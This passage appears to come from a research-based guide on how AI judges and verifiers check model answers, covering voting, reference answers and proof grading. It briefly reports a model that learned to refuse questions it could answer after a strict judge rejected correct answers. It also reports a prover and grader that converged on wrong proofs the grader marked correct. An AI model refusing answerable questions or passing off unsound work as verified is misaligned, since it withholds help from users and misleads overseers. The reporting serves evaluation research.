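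In one case, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 12 training questions about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia, but a judge set to be strict rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of the questions about other former capitals that it had previously got right. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it still gave the right capital for 94% of them.

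To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied a more lenient judge's verdicts and changed only the 12 on former capitals. The trained model refused to answer 5% of questions about former capitals it knew when all 12 were accepted, and 90% when all 12 were rejected. The problem was hard to see in overall accuracy or the rate of "I don't know" answers.

These judges read the candidate answer and scored it, so the experiment doesn't test verifiers that solve the question first. But such a verifier also makes its mistaken rejections where its own knowledge is weak, and these are likely to be concentrated in particular kinds of question. Adding judges would not necessarily help, because when one of four judges from different companies rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases.

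### Solving the problem again

The easiest response to a mismatch is to have the verifier solve the question a few more times, which can reveal that its first answer was a slip. For example, Opus solved the interval task in one attempt out of three, so a second or third attempt would probably have shown that its solution was unreliable.

A model's repeated agreement with itself is weak evidence that its answer is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 answers that graduate students had collected from the GPT-4.1 family, 50 per question. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, instructed to reason step by step, the figure was 28%. Newer models make fewer errors on such questions, but they can still repeat the same mistake in every attempt.

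Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, give a formula for when more votes help. Let *p* be the probability that an attempt is right, and *κ* the share of wrong attempts that give the most popular wrong answer. The right answer's expected lead in the vote is

p − κ(1 − p).

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on a question. If half of its wrong attempts agree with one another, the lead is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, and a large enough vote will pick the right answer. If 90% of them agree, the lead is 0.40 − 0.54 = −0.14, and more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Running the same model again changes neither *p* nor *κ*, so it can't make a negative lead positive, but using a different model might.

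### Asking different models

Shen and Yao tested this on questions where Qwen3-8B's final answer differed from the one it favored partway through its reasoning. Three other models (DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini) solved each of these questions without seeing either answer, and their vote decided between the two.

On two tests that require combining facts from several passages, this vote was right in 54% and 55% of the disputed cases. With the same voting rule, three fresh attempts by Qwen3-8B gave the right answer in only 19% and 25%. The gap was smaller on a test of reasoning about stories, at 56% against 51%.

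Some of the advantage may come from strength and not just difference, since Llama-3.3-70B is much larger than Qwen3-8B. However, the same three models also improved an 80B Qwen model's results, from 66.0% to 68.5% on the story test and from 76.9% to 78.0% on MMLU-Pro.

When Shen and Yao showed the other models both of Qwen's solutions and asked which was right, instead of having them solve the question themselves, the majority chose the later solution more than 90% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, they chose it in 6% of cases on the story test and 27% on MMLU-Pro. When the two answers differ, a new model should therefore receive only the question.

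Different models still share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Extra votes help only if the added models are good at the task and make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found more agreement on wrong answers among models that came from the same developer, had similar sizes or were highly accurate. Someone combining models can avoid the first two, but will usually want accurate models.

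### Comparing the derivations where they part

When both models have shown their working, a judge may be able to settle the dispute by checking only the first step where they differ, rather than the whole derivation. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) notes that places where solutions disagree are strong clues to where the errors are.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Voting*, built a system that works this way. It draws three solutions from a small model, finds conflicting claims about the same quantity, and sends them to a larger verifier. The verifier sees the question, the two claims and some nearby text, but not the final answers or how many solutions reached each one. It first works out the disputed fact, then decides which claim matches. If the verifier refutes a claim that the majority answer depends on, the small model writes one new solution.

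In one problem, 30 bees leave a hive, 15 return, and another 60 leave. The question is how many come back when all the bees still outside return. The three solutions gave 90, 15 and 75, and the system broke the tie by choosing the first. The solution that gave 90 had added 30 and 60, while the one that gave 75 had calculated (30 − 15) + 60. The verifier worked out the number of bees outside and refuted the answer of 90, and the system changed its answer to 75.

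The overall gains were small. Over 4,868 questions, the system corrected 63 of Qwen2.5-7B's majority answers and changed 29 from right to wrong. With Llama-3.1-8B, it corrected 38 and changed 7 from right to wrong. Average accuracy across the five tests rose by 0.65 percentage points for Qwen and 0.41 for Llama. In a smaller test of 160 questions, simpler versions of the system did about as well as the full one, so it isn't clear that the elaborate matching of claims is necessary.

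This approach shows the verifier part of the candidate's working again, which brings back some risk of anchoring. Hiding the final answers and asking for the disputed fact first should reduce that risk, but Liu and colleagues did not measure it separately.

### Passing the case to a person

A person who can solve the problem can settle a mismatch without relying on either model. The evidence for this approach is mostly indirect and concerns how many errors mismatches would bring to the person's attention.

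Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for two models that judge whether claims are true. If the more accurate one accepts a share *p* of false claims, and both accept a share *f*, disagreement exposes

1 − f / p

of the more accurate model's errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent errors would overlap on 0.5% of false claims, and disagreement would expose 90% of the better model's errors. If the better model's errors were all shared, it would expose none. In the earlier example of two models from one family with 20% error rates, 9.8% of false claims got past both, so only about half of the errors would come to light. Questions with many possible wrong answers should do better, since two models can both be wrong and still disagree.

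The earlier table shows how many cases the person would have to review. With two 80% models and no shared errors, the person would review 36 cases in 100 and find 20 wrong candidates. With the shared errors in the middle column, the person would review only 24 cases, but would never see 6 of the wrong answers. With the 95% author and 60% verifier, the person would review 43 cases to find 5 errors, and might stop taking the mismatches seriously. Other models could try the disputed questions first, leaving the person only the cases in which no answer has clear support.

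### When the verifier is weaker than the author

A smaller verifier isn't necessarily weaker. In Zhou's experiments, Qwen3-4B could check Gemma-3-12B, a model three times its size, because it solved nearly all the problems itself. Haiku did better than Opus on the interval task for the same reason. A verifier's strength relative to the model it checks depends on how accurately each solves the questions in use, with the settings each will have.

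If the verifier is worse at the task than the author, its matches are still useful. In the last column of the table, the 60% verifier confirmed 57 of the author's answers, all correct. In practice the two models can make the same mistake and match on a wrong answer, so the developer should check a sample of the matches against known answers. A mismatch is a reason to look again, but for most purposes the author's answer should stand until something better than the verifier contradicts it. In training, a mismatch with such a verifier is a poor reason to withhold reward, because most of the answers penalized would be right.

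When checking an answer is much easier than solving the problem, a model that is weak at solving may be a more useful verifier if it doesn't attempt the problem first. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers helped most on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles, and less on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

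## Giving the verifier a reference answer

A verifier that can't solve a problem may still be able to check a proposed answer by comparing it with the correct one. The check then depends less on the verifier's own ability. In Chen and colleagues' hidden-solver model, that ability limits how well a judge can do without a reference.

The check can still fail. The reference may be wrong, the verifier may ignore it, or a good answer may not resemble it.

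### What an answer key adds

In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) measured how much a reference answer helps when the judge is a current frontier model. They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a group of devices is, and computed the right answers from a database of 45,441 device records. Six question-answering systems, all built on Qwen3-14B, produced 4,530 answers, and 20.4% of them were right.

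With so many wrong answers, plain agreement with the answer key is misleading, because a judge that rejected everything would agree with it 79.6% of the time. Han and colleagues therefore report *Cohen's kappa* (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Without the key, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 23.0% of the answers, while 20.4% were correct according to the key. Two graders accepting answers at random at those rates would agree on 66.0% of them (0.230 × 0.204 + 0.770 × 0.796). Opus agreed with the key on 84.9%, so its κ is (0.849 − 0.660) / (1 − 0.660), or 0.56, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

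| Judge | Given besides the question and answer | κ | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Nothing | 0.56 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Material the system retrieved | 0.58 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Answer key | 0.98 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Nothing | 0.09 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Material the system retrieved | 0.23 | 30.1% | 40.9% |
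| Qwen3-14B | Answer key | 0.67 | 10.3% | 16.6% |

The retrieved material hardly helped Opus, because eight passages can't establish a median over hundreds of devices. Having the judge solve the problem first wouldn't have helped much either, since it can't compute the answer without the database.

Opus had the most trouble checking the one system that could query the database directly. Without the answer key, it accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers. When it also saw the queries and their results, it caught some faulty queries, such as one that computed a mean instead of a median, but still accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers. With the key, it accepted 0.8%.

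The smaller judge made many mistakes even with the reference answer, so comparing two answers isn't trivial for a weak model. Without the reference answer, the judge reversed the ranking of the systems, giving first place to the one that retrieved nothing and was right only 4.2% of the time.

In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) also found that judges without a reference gave wrong answers too much credit. In their experiments, which covered three languages, adding a reference changed as many as 85% of the judges' verdicts in some settings, though the typical figure was lower. On a sample that people had also graded, the changes generally brought the judges' verdicts closer to the human ones. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample with references before using it without them.

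### Who writes the reference

Han and colleagues could compute their references, but most developers have to get them from a person or a model. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared these options. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, spending about an hour on each question. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response, and the financial professionals graded the responses to the finance questions. The researchers left out the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

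Five of the models then acted as judges. In one test, the judge chose between a right and a wrong response to the same question, once in each order. If its choice changed with the order, the researchers counted a tie. The table shows κ with the human graders for three of the judges, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| Judge | Its own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
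|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

On questions GPT-4o couldn't answer, its κ values correspond to choosing the right response about 65% of the time with no reference, 58% with its own answer and 92% with a human one, if we ignore ties and take chance agreement as 50%. The judge's own answer helped only when it was right, the same pattern Lin and colleagues found with self-reference. A human reference helped every judge on both kinds of question, but far more on those the judge couldn't answer.

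A cheap judge with a good reference can therefore replace an expensive one that has none. Krumdick and colleagues found that the small Qwen2.5-7B could judge the same responses better with human references than GPT-4o did without them.

A human doesn't have to write the reference, though. On questions that the human graders said GPT-4o had answered correctly, the researchers compared human references with GPT-4o's own answers. Across the five judges, κ was 0.69 with the human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, and 0.46 with no reference. The difference between the two kinds of reference was within the margins of error. Checking a model's answer is usually less work than writing one, so using checked model answers as references could save a lot of labor.

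The saving applies only to questions the model gets right. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, so someone would have had to correct or replace its answers to the other 32%. Those are also the questions on which judges most need a reference.

### What a faulty reference does

Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges references that people had edited to contain an error and a wrong final answer. This lowered κ to 0.21, less than half its value without a reference. The judges accepted few wrong responses but rejected many right ones, because these contradicted the reference.

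A reference taken at random from another question did not cause this harm, and κ was 0.50. A judge can presumably detect that an answer about lease accounting is irrelevant to a question about bond yields, but a worked solution with one bad step looks like a normal reference. Small errors in an answer key are therefore more dangerous than glaring ones.

Errors in reference answers can be common. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers that came with MT-Bench's 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked them and found that 15 had either a wrong final answer or invalid reasoning behind a right one. Evaluations that used the original references therefore graded some correct answers against incorrect ones.

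Another risk arises when the same model writes the reference and the candidate. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted more wrong responses when they had written the responses themselves, especially when they had no reference or had written that too. This is probably because a model repeats its errors when it writes the reference or judges without one.

### When the verifier disagrees with the reference

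A judge given a reference answer can still rely on its own knowledge instead. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing correct references with false ones. For a question whose correct answer is the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, a *plausible swap* changes the reference to another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, while a *random swap* changes it to an unrelated person from the same dataset.

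The judge then graded two candidate answers, one naming Buffon and one naming the person in the new reference. Lee and colleagues counted a verdict as correct if it followed the supplied reference, whether or not it was true. They tested 13 judges on four sets of short factual questions. The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of school science questions, where the drops were largest.

| Judge | Random swap: before → after | Plausible swap: before → after |
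|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

A judge that ignored the reference and used only its own correct knowledge would score 0% after the swap, since it would accept the true answer and reject the one that matched the reference. A judge that rejected everything would score 50%. The worst losses came from rejecting candidates that matched the false reference, so GPT-4o's 49.8% probably means it rejected most of the true answers, which contradicted the reference, and most of the false ones, which contradicted its own knowledge.

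Several comparisons suggest that the judge's belief causes the loss of accuracy. When Lee and colleagues used the judge's own mistaken answer as the false reference, the loss nearly disappeared. The loss was larger when the false reference named a famous person, whom the judge knew more about, and smaller for facts that change quickly, which the judge was probably less certain about. Larger models were not reliably better at following the reference.

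Changing the prompt helped only partly. On SciQ with random swaps, a more forceful instruction reduced GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 because it had more opportunity to argue from its own knowledge. With plausible swaps, step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss slightly. GPT-5 and the Qwen model trained to reason did much better than GPT-4o under any prompt, so the problem is smaller with newer judges. However, Lee and colleagues tested only short factual answers.

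A judge's belief may affect its verdict even when there is no reference. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash check short factual answers for errors. It flagged 20% of the correct answers when it saw the answer alone and 54% when it also saw the question. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to form its own answer, which it then used as a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

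Whether a judge is wrong to overrule the reference depends on the reference's purpose. A company may want answers graded against its current price list, or a teacher may want them graded against the facts in an invented story. In both cases the reference defines what is correct, and a judge that substitutes its own knowledge is wrong. The same applies when the facts have changed since the judge's training.

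Overruling the reference can prevent an error if the reference is only someone's attempt at the right answer. In Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, where the human graders' verdict was the standard, some judges identified the edited reference as wrong and correctly accepted the response. But most acceptances despite a wrong reference were mistakes, such as claiming that the response and the reference agreed when they did not.

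The weight a judge's objection deserves depends on how reliable the judge and the reference are. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time without a reference, its errors are independent of the reference's, and the two never give the same wrong answer. If 98% of the references are right, the two will disagree on 11.8% of questions, and the reference will be right in 83% of those cases. If only 70% of the references are right, they will disagree on 37% of questions, with the reference right in only 19% of those cases and the judge in 73%. Letting the judge overrule a carefully checked answer key would therefore do more harm than good, but making it follow an unchecked one would discard useful warnings.

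### When there are many acceptable answers

Even a correct reference can mislead a judge if it is only one of many good answers. Kumar and colleagues showed this with FRANK, a collection of news summaries in which people had marked each sentence as accurate or not. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash check 320 faulty and 312 accurate sentences for errors. They gave it the summary alone, or added the original article, a correct human-written summary, or both.

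| Given besides the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Accurate sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.57 |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.55 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.77 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty sentences the judge flagged and the share of accurate sentences it did not flag, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The reference summary did not help the judge on its own, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit.

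The likely reason is that two accurate summaries of the same article can include different facts. If the reference gives the cause of a fire and the candidate gives the number of people injured, the reference doesn't support the candidate's sentence. A judge that treats the reference as the evidence will call that sentence unsupported, even though the article confirms it. The judge seems to have relied mainly on the reference even with the article available. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short texts is easier than finding the relevant passage in a long one, but they did not test this explanation.

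On questions with one right answer, the reference instead helped the judge. In HaluEval QA, a set of short factual questions, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.65 with the question and answer alone, 0.85 with a passage containing the facts, and 0.92 with the reference answer. Adding the reference to the passage raised balanced accuracy by 0.05 over the passage alone. Part of the reference's advantage comes from the fact that correct answers in this dataset repeat the reference, which makes them very easy to accept. But the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the passage (85%).

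The summary result comes from one judge and one dataset, but new runs gave almost the same figures. Kumar and colleagues had also predicted before those runs that the reference would do harm. Their prediction adds modest support, since only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met their thresholds.

Research on translation, where a sentence can have many good versions, gives less consistent results. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) reports that a reference translation generally improves AI judges' agreement with people more than the original text does. A judge that relies mainly on the reference can miss an omission or a mistranslated name that only the original would reveal, particularly when the reference itself departs from the original. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), by contrast, a Gemini-3-Flash judge that already had the original text agreed with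 people about equally well with and without a reference. The reference did little harm there, but it didn't help enough to justify the effort of producing it.

### Telling the judge how to use a reference

Open-ended requests, such as writing an email or explaining an idea, may have no source document to check a response against. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, found that a reference answer can help a model judge these responses if the prompt explains how to use it. They had 11 open models choose the better of two responses in five datasets where people had already recorded their preferences. GPT-4o, which was more capable than any of the judges, wrote the references.

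| Prompt | Who wrote the reference | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | No reference | 72.3% |
| Shi and colleagues' comparison | No reference | 73.7% |
| Plain comparison plus reference | The judge | 73.3% |
| Plain comparison plus reference | GPT-4o | 74.0% |
| RefMatch | GPT-4o | 77.7% |
| RefEval | GPT-4o | 79.1% |

With the plain prompt, replacing the judge's own reference with one by GPT-4o gained less than a point. Most of the improvement came with more explicit instructions. RefMatch asks the judge which response is more similar to the reference. RefEval describes the reference as effective and factually correct, and tells the judge to check facts against it, especially numbers. It also tells the judge to work out what makes the reference successful, compare each response with it, and discourage material that goes beyond it.

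Weak judges gained the most. Mistral-7B improved from 47.0% with the plain prompt to 69.6% with RefEval, while Llama-3.1-70B improved only from 85.2% to 85.9%. A strong judge may already be able to recognize a good response, so a reference from a model only somewhat better than itself helps it less.

These gains seem to conflict with the FRANK results, but the judges had different tasks. In FRANK, the judge had to decide whether each sentence was true to an article, and a second summary contains little evidence about that. Shi and colleagues' judges had to decide which response was better overall, and an example of a good response is relevant even if the candidates take a different approach. Choosing between two responses also doesn't require either to match the reference closely, but this can't fully explain the difference, because Shi and colleagues also found gains when the judges scored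 one response at a time.

Telling the verifier to discourage extra material may still carry some of the same risk. A response that adds a useful point missing from the reference could lose to a duller one that stays closer to it. The average results suggest that this happens less often than the reference helps, but a developer who values originality should test for it.

Better judging also improved training. Shi and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to imitate about 60,000 reference responses by DeepSeek-V3, which cost around $40 to generate. The model then learned from its own judgments of its responses. Making those judgments with the references rather than without them raised its score from 67.5 to 73.1 on AlpacaEval and from 53.8 to 58.7 on Arena-Hard, two tests of how well chat models follow instructions. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, the gains over training without them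 were 1.8 and 16.6 points. Both tests use AI judges, so the gains may partly reflect what such judges score highly.

### Letting a program compare the answers

When there is a single right answer, an ordinary program can sometimes compare the response with the reference, so a persuasive explanation can't affect the result. But the same answer can be written in many forms, which makes the comparison harder. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well programs and models handle these variations. The test has 1,000 questions, each with a reference answer, one right response and one wrong response, so guessing would score 50%.

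| Type of answer | math-verify (a program) | Qwen3-4B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 85.6% | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| Algebraic expression | 75.6% | 91.6% | 94.8% |
| Multiple choice | 55.0% | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| Text | 51.6% | 87.6% | 91.4% |

The program, a widely used checker for mathematics, did fairly well on numbers but little better than guessing on multiple-choice and text answers, partly because it is poorly suited to them. If the system requires the fixed answer line described earlier, a few lines of code can compare the multiple-choice letters. Without that format, even a small language model is a better choice.

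The models' scores look high because many of the comparisons are easy. Yan and colleagues made a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five good judges had split three to two. About 71% of these responses are wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would score 71%. GPT-4o (73%) and math-verify (76%) did barely better than that, while gpt-oss-120b scored 88%. CompassVerifier-3B, a small model trained to compare answers with references, scored 85%, so specialized training can evidently make up for much of the difference in size.

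With text answers, the judge must also decide how complete an answer has to be. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on legal questions, an AI judge rejected 15% of the answers that human raters accepted. Some of the rejected answers were accurate but less specific than the judge required. A better reference won't settle such disagreements unless the instructions also state what a sufficient answer must contain.

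### Setting up a reference

These decisions depend on one another, so it helps to take them in order.

1. **Decide whether there is a single right answer.** If there is, use a reference. If there are many and the aim is to check facts, give the verifier the source material instead. It may not need all of it. On answers based on retrieved passages, Kumar and colleagues found that the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text, let the judge find 98% as many errors as the full source did, with slightly more false alarms. If the aim is to compare overall quality, a reference can help, with instructions like those in RefEval.
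2. **Choose who writes the reference.** Compute it from data if possible, as Han and colleagues did. Otherwise, use a person who knows the subject or a model that is clearly stronger than the verifier. Avoid using the verifier itself or the model that wrote the candidate, because the reference may then contain the very mistake the check is supposed to catch.
3. **Verify it.** Ideally, someone who can solve the problem checks every reference, including the reasoning if the verifier will see it. If there are too many, check a random sample. A sample of 40 with no errors still leaves room for an error rate of about 7%, so high-stakes uses need a larger one.
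4. **Decide whether the verifier may overrule it.** If the reference defines the correct answer or someone has checked it carefully, tell the verifier to follow it even when it disagrees. Before relying on this, swap a few references for false ones, as Lee and colleagues did, and see whether the verifier obeys. If the references are less reliable, have the verifier grade against the reference and report separately whether it thinks the reference is wrong. A person can then review the objections, and a correction to the answer key will benefit every later check.
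5. **Use a program for the comparison if the format allows.** For short answers whose wording can vary, the program can accept clear matches and pass the rest to a model, since a mismatch in form doesn't mean that the answer is wrong. That model needs only the question, the reference and the candidate's final answer, not the explanation that came with it.

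## What to hide from the verifier

Giving the verifier a reference answer can help, and so can hiding parts of the submission. A submission usually contains a final answer and the reasoning behind it, and it may also include the author's name, the author's stated confidence, and scores or comments from earlier reviews. Any of these can be useful evidence, but can also sway the verifier more than it should. Blind solving hides them all, but a developer can also hide only some of them.

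### The final answer

If the verifier were given the author's working without the conclusion, it could finish the last steps itself, and a program could compare the two results. This might catch a mistake near the end, such as the miscount that GPT-4 copied in the 2023 inequality problem. An early mistake is harder to catch this way, because a verifier that continues from a wrong step will probably reach the same wrong answer.

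Hiding an answer completely is also difficult. In the price problem, a verifier that reads that the two changes cancel can infer the proposed answer of 100, even if the solution's last line is hidden.

Very few studies have tested this idea directly. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) masked words such as "true", "refuted" and "unsupported" in a fact-checking model's justification so that the text wouldn't reveal the verdict. But it studied how much a verdict depends on its justification, not how a model checks another model's work. The closest measurement comes from a 2023 experiment that compared two ways of asking a model about a fact.

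### Checking facts without the draft in view

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model correct its own false statements. The model writes a draft, lists questions to check its facts, answers them, and revises the draft. In one example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked only where Clinton was born, it answered Chicago.

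The researchers compared several versions using Llama 65B. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers in one prompt that also contains the draft. In the two-step version, it answers the questions in a new prompt without the draft. The factored version gives each question its own prompt, so the answers can't influence one another either. A final version adds a separate call for each question to compare the new answer with the draft.

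| Version | Precision, lists of people by birthplace | Precision, Wikipedia category lists | Factual accuracy score, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9 |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | not reported |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7 |
| Factored, with comparison | not reported | not reported | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft helped on all three tasks. On the biographies it added only 2.9 points, while the explicit comparison added another 7.7. The checks also removed some correct material. On the birthplace lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the average number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38.

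On the category lists, when the verifier answered each question in its own prompt, precision was 22% with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions that stated the claimed fact. When the verifier could see the draft, precision was 15% with both kinds of question. Hiding the claimed fact therefore seems to help a little, but only if the verifier can't read it elsewhere in the prompt. The test had only 55 list questions, so the three-point difference is weak evidence.

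Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023), in *SelfCheck*, applied a similar idea to single steps in mathematics. They had found that asking a model directly whether a step was right was mostly ineffective, partly because the checker tends to repeat the author's errors. Their method uses four separate calls for each step:

1. The model reads the step and describes its aim in one sentence.
2. It picks out the earlier steps and facts that the step relies on.
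3. It carries out the aim using only that information, without seeing the original step.
4. It compares the new version with the original and reports whether they agree, conflict or have no direct bearing on each other.

In one example, the step found the centre and radius of a circle by completing the square. The new version gave a centre of (3, 0) and a radius of 3, which conflicted with the original and revealed a likely error.

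The method then gives the whole solution a confidence score. If *c* steps conflict with their new versions and *u* have no direct bearing, the score is

w = 2 / (1 + e^(c + 0.3u)).

A solution with no problems scores 1, one conflict lowers the score to 0.54, and two lower it to 0.24. A single conflict doesn't rule out the solution, because the check may be wrong. Miao and colleagues, who worked mainly with GPT-3.5, report that discarding low-scoring solutions reduced the proportion of wrong ones by 9% on GSM8K, 22.8% on MathQA and 16.2% on MATH.

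The method can still repeat an error, because the call that describes the aim has read the original step. In the bee problem, if that call described the aim as adding the 30 bees to the 60, the new version would also give 90.

Both 2023 methods depend on what the model already knows, so they can confirm a false belief. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes this as a particular problem in engineering, where answers depend on detailed and current information. It combines Chain-of-Verification with a document search.

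Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to check their own answers. For each training example, a model answered a factual question, then answered a related test question without seeing its first answer. It then answered the original question again, this time seeing the test question and its answer to it. If the two answers to the original question conflicted, the example ended with the model declining to answer. In one version of the training, Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers on a trivia test fell from 22.0% of questions to 9.7%, while its right answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.3%. However, the trained model appears to write the whole sequence in a single reply, so it can see its first answer when it checks itself.

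### The reasoning

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) measured how judges are affected by seeing the reasoning behind an answer. Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions from a collection of real search queries and got 23.2% right. Each judge saw either the answer alone or the answer with Qwen3-8B's reasoning. The table gives the judges' error rates without and with the reasoning, calculated from the paper's figures.

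| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 0.35 → 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 0.46 → 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 0.62 → 0.48 |

When shown the reasoning, the small judge accepted almost every answer. Claude became much stricter, rejecting nearly half of the right answers and most of the wrong ones. Its overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but mainly because most of the answers were wrong, so rejecting more answers raised accuracy. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

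A capable judge can reject a correct answer because the reasoning contains a mistake. Tu and colleagues point out that developers usually train reasoning models on whether the final answer is correct, so a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning.

Judges also reacted to how smoothly the reasoning read. When the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant sentences at the start of the reasoning, such as one about the length of the Earth's orbit, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18% and Qwen3-8B's from 91% to 61%, although the answers were the same. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more answers.

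These judges had to give a verdict immediately, without reasoning of their own. A judge allowed to reason first might make better use of the author's reasoning, so the results apply most directly to quick checks that use little compute.

A developer can also show the verifier a short argument and hide the author model's private reasoning. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), the author model gives its answer, three to five claims that can be checked separately, and a brief paragraph connecting them. The verifier can accept, reject, or challenge the weakest claim. After a challenge, the author model must defend the claim or change its answer.

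Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended its answers to GPQA science questions this way to a smaller verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 77% of the answers unchanged, and 84.2% of those were right, about 30 percentage points higher than for the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, some weaker pairs did so badly that acceptance no longer indicated a better answer. Sedoc and colleagues don't isolate the effect of hiding the private reasoning, so the benefit may come from the challenges instead.

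### Long proofs

A proof has no short answer to match, and hiding its reasoning would leave nothing to check. Systems that write proofs usually have a solver and a grader, often the same model in two roles. The grader lists the faults in a draft, the solver fixes them, and the cycle repeats.

In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe how repeated grading and revision can end with the prover and the grader agreeing on a wrong proof. Each round removes the faults the grader can see, so the draft becomes more convincing to it whether or not the central argument is sound. Eventually the grader dismisses a fatal gap as a minor slip. They cite an earlier system whose solutions to 28 of 30 olympiad problems earned full marks from its own grader five times in a row. A grader that had a human reference solution judged most of those solutions completely wrong.

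One remedy is to test disputed claims separately from the proof. When progress stalls, the model picks out up to three statements that the proof depends on and writes the opposite of each. In one geometry problem, one of these statements was that three particular points lie on a line. Fresh copies of the solver then try to prove each statement and its opposite without seeing the original proof. If the statement holds, the next draft can use it. If the opposite holds, the solver has a reason to abandon the approach.

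With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system scored 55% on the 30 problems. Without the extracted claims it scored 34.3%, even though it was allowed as many tokens per problem as the full system used on its hardest one. The procedure as a whole clearly helped, but the version without the claims also lacked the extra lemmas and the attempts to disprove them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a fresh context.

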